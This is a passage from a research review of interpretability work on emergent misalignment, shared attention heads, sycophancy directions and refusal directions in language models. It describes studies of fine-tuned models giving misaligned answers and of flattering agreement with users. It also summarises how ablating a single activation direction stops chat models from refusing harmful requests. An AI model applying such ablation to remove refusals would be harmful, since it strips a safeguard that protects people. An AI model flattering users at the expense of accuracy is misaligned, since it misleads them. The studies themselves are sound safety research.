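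Drake and Eberstadt found that steering a model away from a direction during training can backfire. They fully fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice while steering its activations away from the persona direction. The rate of misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%, and this result held across three seeds. Steering along random directions did not raise the rate. One explanation is that the model learned to compensate for the steering and kept doing so after the steering stopped. The increase would then be compatible with the task requiring that direction, because the model would have learned to push along it more strongly.

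Their other interventions suggest a partly shared component. Adding the direction to another model that had only pretraining in common with the first produced 2.8% misaligned answers, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. Removing a model's own direction reduced misalignment from 21% to 10%.

### Shared attention heads

Models can also share the parts that produce a direction. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three LoRA models from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. For each model, they copied the output of one attention head at a time into the original model and measured how far this moved the activations at layer 23 towards the misalignment direction.

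Three of the 368 heads were among the top five in all three models. If each model's top five were random, the expected number of such heads would be about 0.001. The number expected by chance is somewhat higher because heads close to layer 23 have an advantage, but the match is still striking.

Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model:

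| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing five random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random heads came from the same layers as the selected ones. The results show that the selected heads matter, although more than half of the misalignment in the medical model did not depend on them.

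Haseeb and Tahir also moved the outputs of the three shared heads between models. Replacing the heads' outputs in one fine-tuned model with those of the original model reduced its preference for misaligned answers. Using another fine-tuned model's outputs instead restored between 59% and 119% of the lost preference, with the lowest figure coming from the medical model's outputs in the financial model. The heads therefore have similar effects in all three models, though not always equally strong ones.

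These results favour a shared component that extends to the mechanism. However, they rest on nine test prompts, and the prepared answers that Haseeb and Tahir used to find the directions all came from the medical model. All three datasets also use the same advice format. Including a model trained on insecure code would show whether the same heads still matter when the directions do not match.

### Sycophancy with a common component

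Sycophancy, agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy, is a clear example of a task whose directions share a component but otherwise differ. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) used system prompts to make a Gemma-2 model agree for three different reasons: to keep the peace warmly, to win approval through flattery, or to avoid conflict out of anxiety. They ran 948 situations with each prompt and subtracted the activations produced under a neutral prompt.

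The three kinds of agreement shared one dominant direction and differed mainly in weaker ones. From layer 14 onwards, a linear probe could identify the kind of agreement perfectly, while a judge that saw only the answers was right 57.8% of the time. The three would have seemed the same or to have little in common, depending on whether one compared only the strongest direction or only the weaker ones.

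Jain and colleagues then tested the eight strongest directions for each kind of sycophancy. Adding them to a neutral run recovered 98% of the behavioural change for flattery, 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance. Removing them from a sycophantic run had less than 7% of the effect on the output that removing all of the layer's activations had. The directions can therefore produce the behaviour, but the behaviour doesn't depend on them at the tested layer, which is evidence against a required direction.

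The removal test was quite lenient, however. Jain and colleagues removed the directions at only one layer and only at the last token, and they left the system prompt in the context. Attention heads in later layers could attend to the prompt again and restore what was removed. A fine-tuned model has no such prompt, so removal might have a larger effect there. The system prompts also differed, which makes the probe's perfect accuracy less surprising, although the probe still reached 96.7% when only the situations created the pressure to agree.

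All of this evidence comes from a single model with fixed weights. To extend the result to fine-tuning methods, researchers would need to train several models to agree with users, for example one by SFT on flattering answers and another by DPO on users' preferences, and look for the same pattern.

### Refusal as one direction or several

Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that removing one direction from the activations can stop a chat model from refusing harmful requests. The direction is the mean activation on harmful prompts minus the mean on harmless ones. Later work suggests that the best direction varies between models, which would make this result weaker evidence for a canonical direction than it seems.

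Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SKIN-DEEP*, compared this mean-difference direction with two others in six models: the direction along which the activations vary most, and the direction whose variance had grown most relative to the base model. They removed each direction at one layer and counted how many of 100 harmful requests the model refused. Removing the direction of greatest variance had the clearest effect in Llama-3.1-8B, while removing the mean-difference direction had the clearest effect in Qwen-2.5-7B and SOLAR-10.7B. Removing any one of the three reduced refusals in one version of Mistral. In two of the six models, none of the removals produced a clear drop.

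However, the directions were often related. In five of eight models, the mean-difference direction was within 20° of a five-dimensional subspace that alignment training had emphasised, so at least 88% of the direction's squared length lay in that subspace, compared with about 0.1% for a random direction. This fits a small shared subspace better than a single required direction, and agrees with Sharma and colleagues' finding that different kinds of refusal have both common and specific parts.

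The failed removals are weak evidence against a required direction, because Lee and colleagues intervened at only one layer. In Soligo and colleagues' experiment, removing the direction at every layer worked far better than removing it at one. The models also come from different base models, so each could have a different required direction. To test whether refusal has a canonical direction for one base model, researchers would need to use several methods to train that model to refuse, then remove each resulting model's direction from the others.

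### How multi-task training narrows the choice

A narrow task may not constrain a model enough to produce one solution. Suppose a network could use any of 100 internal representations, and a random 30 of them work for each task. About 9 would then work for any two tasks, and about 3 for any three. Two networks that each learn three tasks should therefore be more alike than two that each learn one. Huh and colleagues call this idea the multitask scaling hypothesis.

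In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained small transformers from scratch to answer geometric questions about 5,075 cities, such as how far apart two cities are or whether two lines between cities cross. The networks saw the cities only as code numbers, so they had to work out where the cities are to answer well. Networks trained on different single tasks arranged the cities internally in very different ways, and so did some networks trained on the same task with different seeds, although the networks reached high accuracy on all but one task.

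Networks trained on two or three tasks were much more alike, even when they had no task in common. Their average CKA was about 0.85 in layers 4 to 6. Networks therefore tend to reach a common solution when trained on several tasks, but not when trained on one. Because CKA ignores rotations, Park's result describes how similarly the networks arrange the cities and doesn't show that they share directions.

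In Park's next experiment, which is closer to fine-tuning, a network already trained on all seven tasks was trained on examples of one task that involved 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. After training on angles, the network could also use the new cities in the other tasks, but after training on distances, it could use them only for distances. Fine-tuning on one task therefore did not always add the new cities to the representation that all seven tasks shared.

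Most comparisons of fine-tuning methods use one narrow task, such as school mathematics, which may be where the methods are most likely to reach different solutions. To test this, researchers could use SFT and DPO to train some models on one task and others on a mixture of several, keeping the total number of examples the same. If adding tasks raises the overlap between SFT and DPO models towards the overlap between models trained with the same recipe, the methods probably diverged on the single task because it constrained the model so little.
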